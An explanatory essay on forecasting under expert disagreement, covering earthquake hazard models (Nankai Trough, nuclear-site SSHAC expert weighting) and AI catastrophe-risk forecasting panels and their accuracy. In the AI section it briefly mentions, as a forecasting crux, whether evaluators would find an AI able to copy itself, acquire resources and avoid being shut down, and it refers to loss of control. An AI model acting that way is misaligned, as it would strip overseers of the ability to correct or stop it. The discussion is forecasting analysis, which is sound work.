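The 2014 model, the third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, used a logic tree with 1,440 branches to estimate long-term earthquake rates. It also let earthquakes spread across several faults, whereas the 1988 group had treated most segments as breaking separately. Earthquake studies of nuclear sites also use logic trees, and experts supply the branch weights.

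Jackson and Kagan object that the newer official models are harder to prove wrong because they have more adjustable parameters. They have a point, since few outcomes would clearly contradict a forecast spread over hundreds of branches. But the same is true of any honest forecast made with little evidence. The logic tree can still be scored as a whole, and each branch can be scored separately if the group publishes its results along with its weight. Bakun and Lindh's forecast was easy to prove wrong because it claimed far more than six earthquakes could support.

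### One method for the Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough runs along the Pacific coast of central and western Japan, where one plate slides beneath another. It has produced earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more roughly every 90 to 150 years, most recently in 1944 and 1946. Japan's Earthquake Research Committee, a government panel, publishes the probability of another such earthquake within 30 years. The figure rose from 60–70% in 2013 to about 80% in January 2025, and China Daily (2025) reported that the latest rise came only from the passage of time.

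These figures relied on the time-predictable model, which had already failed at Parkfield in 2004. The model was applied to uplift at Muroto, a port in Kochi prefecture that rises in each great earthquake. The port rose about 1.8 metres in 1707, and the next earthquake came 147 years later. It rose about 1.2 metres in 1854, and the next came about 90 years later, in 1946. It rose slightly less that time, so the model gave a wait of about 88 years, ending in the mid-2030s. A method using only the dates of past earthquakes gave a longer wait and a much lower probability.

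The committee knew this in 2013. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (2025), in *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について*, explains that the second method gave 10–30% at the time. The committee put 60–70% in the main text and 10–30% only in the explanatory text, and it updated only the higher figure each year. The headquarters says that the committee had not judged the first method scientifically better, but kept the approach of its 2001 edition because no established model existed. The committee normally grades the reliability of its forecasts, but its 2013 preface says that it left this one ungraded, partly because its model was not established. California's working group, by contrast, printed a grade of E beside its weakest number.

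Seismologists objected that the relationship between uplift and waiting time rested on two completed gaps at a single port, and that the uplift figures came from old measurements of the harbour's depth, whose errors the calculation ignored. They also objected that the committee used the method nowhere else in Japan, so the public could not fairly compare Nankai with other places. In 2022 the geophysicist Manabu Hashimoto asked in the title of a review whether the official probability was inflated. In 2011, after the Tohoku earthquake, Geller criticised the official maps more broadly, pointing out that since 1979 the earthquakes that killed ten or more people in Japan had struck places to which the maps gave a relatively low probability. In a 2013 preface, the committee admitted that its earlier assessments had not been able to cover an earthquake as large as Tohoku.

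### Two ranges side by side

On 26 September 2025 the committee published both methods together. According to Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), this was the first time the committee had listed two probabilities side by side.

| | Uses the port's uplift | Uses earthquake dates only |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year probability, as of January 2025 | about 60% to 90% or more | 20% to 50% |
| Data | uplift and dates | dates |
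| Used for other ocean trenches? | no | yes |

The second column uses the Brownian passage time model, which assumes that stress builds up steadily, with random ups and downs, until it reaches a limit and the fault breaks. It needs only the average time between earthquakes and how much that time varies. The method in the first column also uses how far the last earthquake lifted the ground at the port. The stress level at the start of each cycle depends on that uplift, so a small uplift in 1946 means a shorter wait. The STAR-E Project (2025), a Japanese research programme in statistical seismology, traces this version to papers by Ogata in 2002 and Nomura and colleagues in 2011.

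The committee also allowed for errors in the uplift data and for the small number of earthquakes, so it published ranges instead of single figures. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) gives the first range as 60% to 94.5% or higher. Each range is a 70% credible interval, so if its model is right, the true probability has a 70% chance of lying inside it. Neither range allows for the possibility that its model is wrong. Anyone who wants to include that doubt has to consider both ranges, which do not overlap.

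A draft summary from the headquarters says that the committee could not rank the two methods scientifically, so it presented both, and that the debate over the time-predictable model remains unresolved. The committee did not assign weights to the methods. Averaging the midpoints of the two ranges (75% and 35%) would give about 55%, which falls between the ranges.

The headquarters' summary of key points strongly recommends that officials tell residents only that the risk is in Rank III, the highest of three classes. If they need a number, they should emphasise the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt. Tokushima Prefecture's explanation of the revision defines Rank III as a probability of 26% or more. Both methods' ranges reach that threshold, but the lower range starts at 20%, so part of it falls in a lower class.

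Some local leaders were unhappy, including Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, who told Tokyo Weekender that the gap between the figures was "extremely confusing". The complaint is fair, because the committee gave the public two ranges without saying how much confidence to place in each. But the gap also existed in 2013, when mayors did not hear about it. Both ranges are consistent with what Naoshi Hirata, the committee's chairman, told Jiji Press, that the earthquake "may be more than 30 years away but may come within a year."

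Waiting 30 years will not settle the dispute either. An earthquake in that time would favour the higher figure by about 2 to 1, and the absence of one would favour the lower figure by slightly more than that.

The advice to emphasise the higher number suits households on the Nankai coast, which should secure their furniture and plan an escape route whether the probability is 35% or 75%. It is less suitable for a ministry dividing money between regions. *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the committee raised the 30-year probability of a magnitude 7.8 to 8.5 earthquake off Nemuro, in Hokkaido, to around 90%. Quoting 60–90% for Nankai makes the two places look similar, but the comparable figure for Nankai is 20–50%. A government may still have good reason to spend more on Nankai, because far more people live near the coast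 there and an earthquake would do more damage.

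## Nuclear-site earthquake studies and the weight given to one expert

Every branch of a logic tree has a weight, and when an event is very rare, one branch can determine the result. This happened in the 1980s, when two American teams estimated how often strong earthquake shaking would hit the same nuclear power plants. Their median estimates were fairly close, but their means were far apart, partly because the model of one specialist, known as Expert 5, predicted unusually strong shaking. The teams' sponsors later set up a committee, whose 1997 method for handling expert disagreement became the basis of US regulatory guidance.

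### Two studies of the same plants

Both teams used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. The analyst needs to know where earthquakes occur, how often, and how large they can be, and needs a ground-motion model, which gives the strength of shaking at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that specialists disagree about all of these inputs. Each combination of their opinions gives a different hazard estimate, and the analyst has to summarise the estimates.

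Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) did one study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covering the 69 eastern sites with operating plants. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did the other for a group of nuclear utilities (Cornell 1991, *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard*). The final reports came out in 1989.

*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes how differently the two teams handled ground motion. Livermore asked each member of a panel to weight a set of models, and kept discussion to a minimum to avoid influencing anyone. At EPRI, a few analysts held workshops, then chose three models and weighted them themselves. An unusual opinion could therefore go directly into Livermore's result, whereas EPRI's analysts could leave it out.

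The US Department of Energy (DOE), which had its own nuclear sites, examined the difference in *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992). Expert 5 had estimated eastern shaking from western data, using a model based on earthquake intensity, a scale of what people feel and how badly buildings are damaged. DOE's account of the *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991* reports doubts about the model's assumptions and about whether it fitted eastern recordings as well as the other experts' models did. Because Expert 5 dominated the upper part of Livermore's distribution, the group thought Livermore's mean might be unrealistic. One reviewer, in a comment printed by DOE, estimated that including Expert 5 changed the estimated peak ground acceleration by 25–40%.

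For sites covered by both studies, DOE allowed managers to keep older hazard values or to combine the two median curves, leaving the outlier, Expert 5, out of Livermore's. They then applied a correction factor for uncertainty, which added a safety margin that no longer depended on one person's model.

Expert 5 does not explain the whole gap. The working group thought the studies differed mainly in how they assessed uncertainty, and it questioned how well the experts understood uncertainty. In the early 1990s Livermore consulted its experts again and used a narrower range of ground-motion uncertainty. DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) shows that this significantly lowered the mean hazard at the Savannah River nuclear site. Even so, Budnitz and colleagues report that nobody found a completely satisfactory explanation for the gap. The NRC later assessed the risk to plants with three sets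 of mean hazards: EPRI's from 1989, Livermore's from 1994 and its own, based on the US Geological Survey's 2008 estimates.

### The mean and the median

Suppose four experts put the chance of damaging shaking at a plant at 1 in 100,000 a year, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000. The mean is

(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) / 5 = 0.000208, or about 1 in 4,800.

The mean is 21 times the median, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of the mean. The table shows how the mean and median change when the panel changes.

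| Panel | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 1 in 100,000, one at 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The fifth expert leaves | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five more experts join the majority | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A second expert moves to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A third expert moves to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The fifth expert says 1 in 10 million instead | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

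The mean is the right figure for an owner who thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct. If the damage would cost $10 billion, the mean gives an expected loss of about $2.1 million a year. The median gives $100,000 a year, which leaves out a view that the owner believes has a 20% chance of being right. The median would leave it out even if two of the five experts held it.

DOE relied on the median because it was the most stable estimate, since one mistaken model can't move it. The fifth expert has a 20% weight in the mean because the panel has five members, and nobody has shown that the expert has a 20% chance of being right. Adding five more mainstream experts would almost halve the mean hazard, even if no one had learned anything new about earthquakes.

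A high outlier moves the mean much more than a low one. A fifth expert who said 1 in 10 million would reduce the mean by only a fifth, but even a 1% weight on the expert who said 1 in 1,000 would double the mean hazard, to 1 in 50,000. The choice between mean and median therefore depends mostly on how much weight the outlier deserves. The mean is better for decisions if someone can defend the weights; otherwise, the median is safer. Budnitz and colleagues warn that when uncertainty is very large, an average alone is incomplete and decision makers should see the full distribution.

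### Proponents and evaluators

In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Some people involved wanted it to decide which study was correct. The committee declined, and concluded that such studies disagree mainly because their procedures differ. This is consistent with DOE's criticism of Expert 5's model. The model may have been poor, but Livermore's procedure gave the other specialists little chance to challenge it.

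The committee separated two roles that earlier studies had confused. A proponent argues for a particular model, while an evaluator considers all the credible models, questions their proponents, and gives each model a weight. Under this system, Expert 5 could have defended the western-based model as a proponent, but as an evaluator would have had to weight the competing models too.

Budnitz and colleagues held workshops on ground motion. The participants disagreed about which model they would choose if they could use only one, but they gave the models remarkably similar weights when asked to weight the whole set. Some of their apparent disagreement came from being asked to choose a single model.

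These studies aim to represent the "center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that informed specialists would reach if they did the study themselves. The center is where the best-supported values lie, the body holds most of the probability, and the range includes less likely views that specialists can still defend. The NRC's later guidance refers to technically defensible interpretations, which emphasizes the evidence for a view more than how many people hold it.

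The committee wanted the experts to agree that one probability distribution fairly represented the views of the wider field, though it did not expect them to agree on the science. This kind of consensus is much easier to reach than the one the Cycle 25 panel sought, and members do not have to move their own estimates towards a common figure.

At the most demanding level of study, evaluators first give their own estimate and its uncertainty, then estimate what the whole field would conclude if it had the same information. Both answers go on the record, so an expert can, for instance, give a higher estimate than most people's and explain why.

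### Four levels of study

The committee defined four levels of study, so that an ordinary building would not need the same study as a nuclear plant. At the first three levels, the integrator (one person or a small team) is responsible for the result.

| Level | Who evaluates the models | How they learn about other views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrator | Reads the literature |
| 2 | Integrator | Also contacts proponents and people with special knowledge of the data |
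| 3 | Integrator | Also brings them together to debate |
| 4 | Panel of experts | Debates in workshops run by a facilitator, who interviews the members and combines their evaluations |

Budnitz and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary bridge in Illinois. At Level 1 the analyst reads earlier hazard studies. At Level 2 the analyst also talks to a geologist who believes large earthquakes strike the area every 250 to 500 years, and asks how the geologist dated them and what others think of the evidence. At Level 3 the geologist has to defend the claim to other specialists in a workshop.

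Reviewers are involved at every level. A late-stage review happens when the results are nearly finished. The committee calls it a gamble because a serious problem may mean redoing much of the work. In a participatory review, the reviewers follow the study from the start and can correct its course. They may lose some independence by working so closely with the team, but the committee considers the risk worth taking, especially when one integrator makes most of the judgements.

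### When experts should not have equal weights

Budnitz and colleagues would like every study to end with a result the experts accept or with equal weights, because ranking colleagues is contentious and hard to defend to a regulator. But they consider equal weights appropriate only if the experts are equally credible, the panel is a fair sample of the field, and the experts are independent or equally dependent on one another, as they would be if they had all examined the same data and models. Livermore's first study could not ensure that its panel met these conditions because the experts had so little discussion.

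Their main example is an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the damage scale, could occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives this view a weight of 20%. If the expert accepts that only one specialist in a hundred would agree, the facilitator can give it 1% instead. In the invented example above, the same change moves the mean from 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 50,000.

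The facilitator doesn't have to declare the expert wrong, but the result now depends on how popular each view is. Almost all the forecasts of Solar Cycle 25 made between 2015 and 2021 were wrong, so a faithful summary of the field's views would have been wrong too. The committee's test for an outlier helps with this because it requires that the expert's view lack good data or reasoning, as well as being far from everyone else's. A lone expert with strong evidence should keep a substantial weight, though the facilitator and the other panel members decide whether the evidence is strong.

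Critics can therefore object that the method relies on the facilitator's judgement, which is harder to see than judgement built into the arithmetic. The committee responds by making the facilitator take responsibility for the result, explain any unequal weights and document each expert's position. This works only if the study publishes the individual distributions, so that readers can restore the outlier's full weight and see how much the answer changes.

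Cost is the other common complaint. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the NRC's revised guidance, which keeps a series of study levels that increase in cost and complexity. The original committee accepted that most questions don't justify a panel. Organizations can also share the expense. EPRI, DOE and the NRC spent four years building a joint model of earthquake sources, which replaced those that government and industry had used since the late 1980s, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*. Individual plants could then start from this regional model and add local data.

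### Weights from test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed a different solution in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, which Budnitz and colleagues cite. The analyst asks the experts questions whose answers the analyst already knows, then weights each expert by how well they do.

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every test question. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a threshold.

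An expert with a perfect 1–9–9–1 pattern gets a calibration score of 1. An expert with a 5–5–5–5 pattern, where half the true answers lie outside ranges that should contain 90% of them, scores about 0.0001 and would have almost no influence, however eminent.

Cooke's method would remove an outlier for being inaccurate, which is a better reason than disagreeing with colleagues, and it would protect a lone dissenter who did well on the test questions. But the analyst still chooses those questions, and they have to resemble the problem. The analyst could ask ground-motion experts to predict the shaking that instruments recorded in moderate eastern earthquakes, the kind of data that raised doubts about Expert 5's model. The main concern for a nuclear plant is larger and closer earthquakes, for which the East has few recordings, and an expert who predicts shaking well in moderate earthquakes may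 predict it poorly in these.

### Hazards too rare to score

Nobody can realistically check these hazard estimates against what happens. A plant would almost certainly run for 40 years without damaging shaking whether the true chance is 1 in 4,800 or 1 in 100,000 a year, and the total log scores of the two forecasts would then differ by only 0.008. It would take about 11,600 years without damaging shaking at one site to favour the lower figure by 10 to 1. Combining all 69 sites would cut this to about 170 years if they were independent, but they are not, because one earthquake can shake several plants.

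Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem. Years without a catastrophe do little to show whether the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and forecasters can't pool records from 69 sites as they can for earthquakes.

Some parts of a seismic forecast are still testable, such as its predictions of shaking in moderate earthquakes. Analysts can also measure how much a result depends on who was on the panel. McGuire (2012), in *Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America*, did this for past studies with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the original members, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. In the invented panel of five, the outlier would be missing from 33% of the redrawn panels, giving a mean of 1 in 100,000. The outlier would appear once in 41%, giving 1 in 4,800, and more than once in the other 26%,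 giving at least 1 in 2,500. When the mean varies this much, a regulator has reason to look closely at the outlier's evidence. But the bootstrap measures only how precise the mean is, and a panel whose members all made the same mistake would look very precise.

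## AI risk forecasting panels and their record so far

Since 2022, several panels have estimated the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe this century. Their answers range from 0.12% to 20%, depending mostly on whom the organisers asked, and nobody can score them yet. But similar groups predicted what AI systems would be able to do by 2025 or 2026, and most of those forecasts were too low. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025.

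Forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do still give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. If forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, that is therefore only weak evidence that they also underestimated its dangers.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament included both groups because specialists know the subject and superforecasters have a record of accuracy, though only over short periods.

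The two groups ended far apart on the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, quote the medians with 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
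| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The intervals show how much each median might have changed if the institute had recruited other people of the same kind. They give little information about how much individuals disagreed. The middle 90% of all the answers, excluding seven of exactly zero, ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The tournament tested whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and mostly they could not. The gap between them remained after months of argument. The Cycle 25 solar panel had reached agreement because its members had to publish one number, whereas nobody in the tournament had to agree. The comparison is loose, because solar physicists share far more theory and data than the tournament's participants, but it is a reason to suspect that some of the agreement on official panels comes from having to agree.

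### Sceptics and concerned experts

The institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI, and published the results in 2024. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

The participants worked together to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

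Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. Their forecasts were also much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly things could go wrong and whether people would respond in time.

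### Thousands of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more people than tournaments, but respondents don't debate and usually have no incentive to be accurate. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues.

Some respondents were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question.

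Half the respondents answered 5% or less, so together they added at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half added the remaining 13.7 to 16.2 points, so their average answer was between 27% and 32%. A large share of respondents pulled the mean away from the median, whereas in the nuclear-site studies a single outlying expert did so. Of all respondents, 47% gave more than a 10% chance.

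Every respondent to the survey divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016.

To forecast dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. They point out that the confidence interval was narrower in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because respondents had converged. A similar warning would have helped readers interpret the Cycle 25 panel's ±10.

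The wording of the questions affected the forecasts as much as respondents' opinions did. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions mean almost the same thing. The researchers also gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The 50% date for the tasks question was 17 years away for one half and 34 for the other. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts must also judge which curve to fit and how to combine the curves.

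The best-known objection concerns who answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If others like him also stayed away, the survey is missing some dissenters, and no statistic calculated from the answers can correct for their absence.

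Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The check is reassuring about the groups the researchers could identify, but it can't show whether people who share Dietterich's opinions were less likely to reply.

Self-selection can have a very large effect. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%. A poll of 59 attendees at a 2026 summit on existential risk gave a median of 25%. Both groups had chosen to attend events on the subject, so their figures reflect who attended more than they reflect expert opinion.

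### The monthly panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people every month for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks, so AI researchers were a minority of LEAP's "AI experts".

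LEAP publishes more about disagreement than any other AI panel. It reports results separately for the three groups, gives quartiles as well as medians, and summarises the written arguments of forecasters who gave high and low estimates. The full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), also estimates pooled distributions.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see who has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panellists predicted AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Experts raised their predictions by 0.20 on average and superforecasters by 0.39. The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. For example, the superforecasters'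 median date for an AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, while the experts' is 2030.

The median expert gives an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. LEAP defines AGI as a system that beats top professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If most panellists do agree by then, the median forecast date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

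Asking panellists to predict what the panel will later say gives a vague question a definite answer, but it has caused one error. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute misreported a figure of 23% at the launch and later corrected it. It had apparently presented a forecast of other panellists' opinions as the probability of the event itself. The two can differ widely. If everyone is sure that 23% of the panel will hold a view, the chance that a majority will hold it is close to zero.

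In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, complained in 2026 about a different summary. It said the institute's blog post had called superforecasters "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability, while the full report was more nuanced. Both errors were in the summaries, and critics could find them because LEAP publishes the details.

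### What LEAP expects to go wrong

The ninth LEAP survey, in May and June 2026, covered AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Panellists gave separate probabilities for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

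| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the forecasts, rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. In their written answers, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever become so large, as some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

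The panel also forecast a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Such an event could therefore test the panel's views on harm long before 2100.

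The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth survey, which asked the same panel about benefits. The panel's forecasts for a world of rapid AI progress include a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs forecasts of both the benefits and the risk of catastrophe.

These projects are often quoted side by side, but they ask different questions:

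| Forecasters | What they estimated | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2024 study | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts, 2024 study | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
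| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

The LEAP figure of 10% is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, whereas the 3% that experts gave in 2022 was for extinction, which is much less likely. The two figures therefore do not show that experts have become three times as worried.

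### Panels that write prose

Governments have mostly set up panels that review evidence without giving probabilities. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the largest effort so far, the International AI Safety Report, which came out in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts contribute to it, and some 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominate its advisory panel.

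The report describes disagreements among experts. For example, its 2025 edition says that some experts find it implausible that people will lose control of AI systems, some think it likely, and others see a modest probability that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. The description is fair, but it does not give the size of each camp or what its members mean by "likely", so no later event could prove it wrong. The Bank of England's scenarios have the same weakness. The 2024 interim edition printed an objection from Ireland's representative, who thought its language made the outlook seem bleak whatever steps people took.

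The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report that summarises existing research without recommending policies. The mandate does not require members to state probabilities, so if one member thinks the risk is far higher than colleagues do, there may be no record of that member's estimate.

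Warnings from individual scientists are often just as hard to score. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano is dissenting from the panel medians as an outsider, since LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% even with rapid progress. It is unclear how far his view is from that median, because "meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%, and a loss of control need not kill a tenth of humanity.

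### The tournament's first results

The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to four AI results. Three are scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

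| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Superforecasters' log score | Experts' log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | −2.4 | −1.5 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | −2.6 | −1.4 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | −3.8 | −2.5 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | −2.6 | −1.6 |

Both groups thought all four results unlikely, but the experts' forecasts were closer each time. Each result alone favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Combined, the results would favour them by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but faster progress in AI raises all the scores together, so the true weight of the evidence is somewhere in between.

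The experts' advantage disappeared across all 38 questions, on which superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. In 2024 machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. These forecasters consistently underestimated progress in AI, but they did not underestimate technology in general.

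After months of expert debate, the median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the institute found only weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a formula assuming that nothing would change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither formula. The institute notes that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or figures that change slowly, which suits such formulas.

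### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made since early 2025. Todd writes about AI and joined LEAP as a panellist in August 2025. He forecast faster AI progress than most, so his forecasts can stand in for a minority view recorded in advance.

| Question | Typical forecast | A faster forecast | Outcome |
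|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | below 32% | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | well below 23% | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3–3.5 hours | 6 hours (Todd) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |
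| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | – | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
| First major unsolved mathematics problem solved by AI | about 2054 (AI researchers) | 7% by the end of 2027 (Todd) | September 2026, if validated |

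Every outcome exceeded the typical forecast or had nearly reached it with months left. Forecasts of fast progress were closer, but most were still too slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate, since progress has run at 70–90% of the speed it described. Superforecasters and the general public were the least accurate, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised within six months arrived in six to eighteen.

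AI progressed in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of around 2054 for AI solving a problem such as the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 28 years earlier, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. In 2025, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. If the Navier–Stokes result holds up, it will favour the optimists by only 2.7 to 1, because the question allowed fifteen years.

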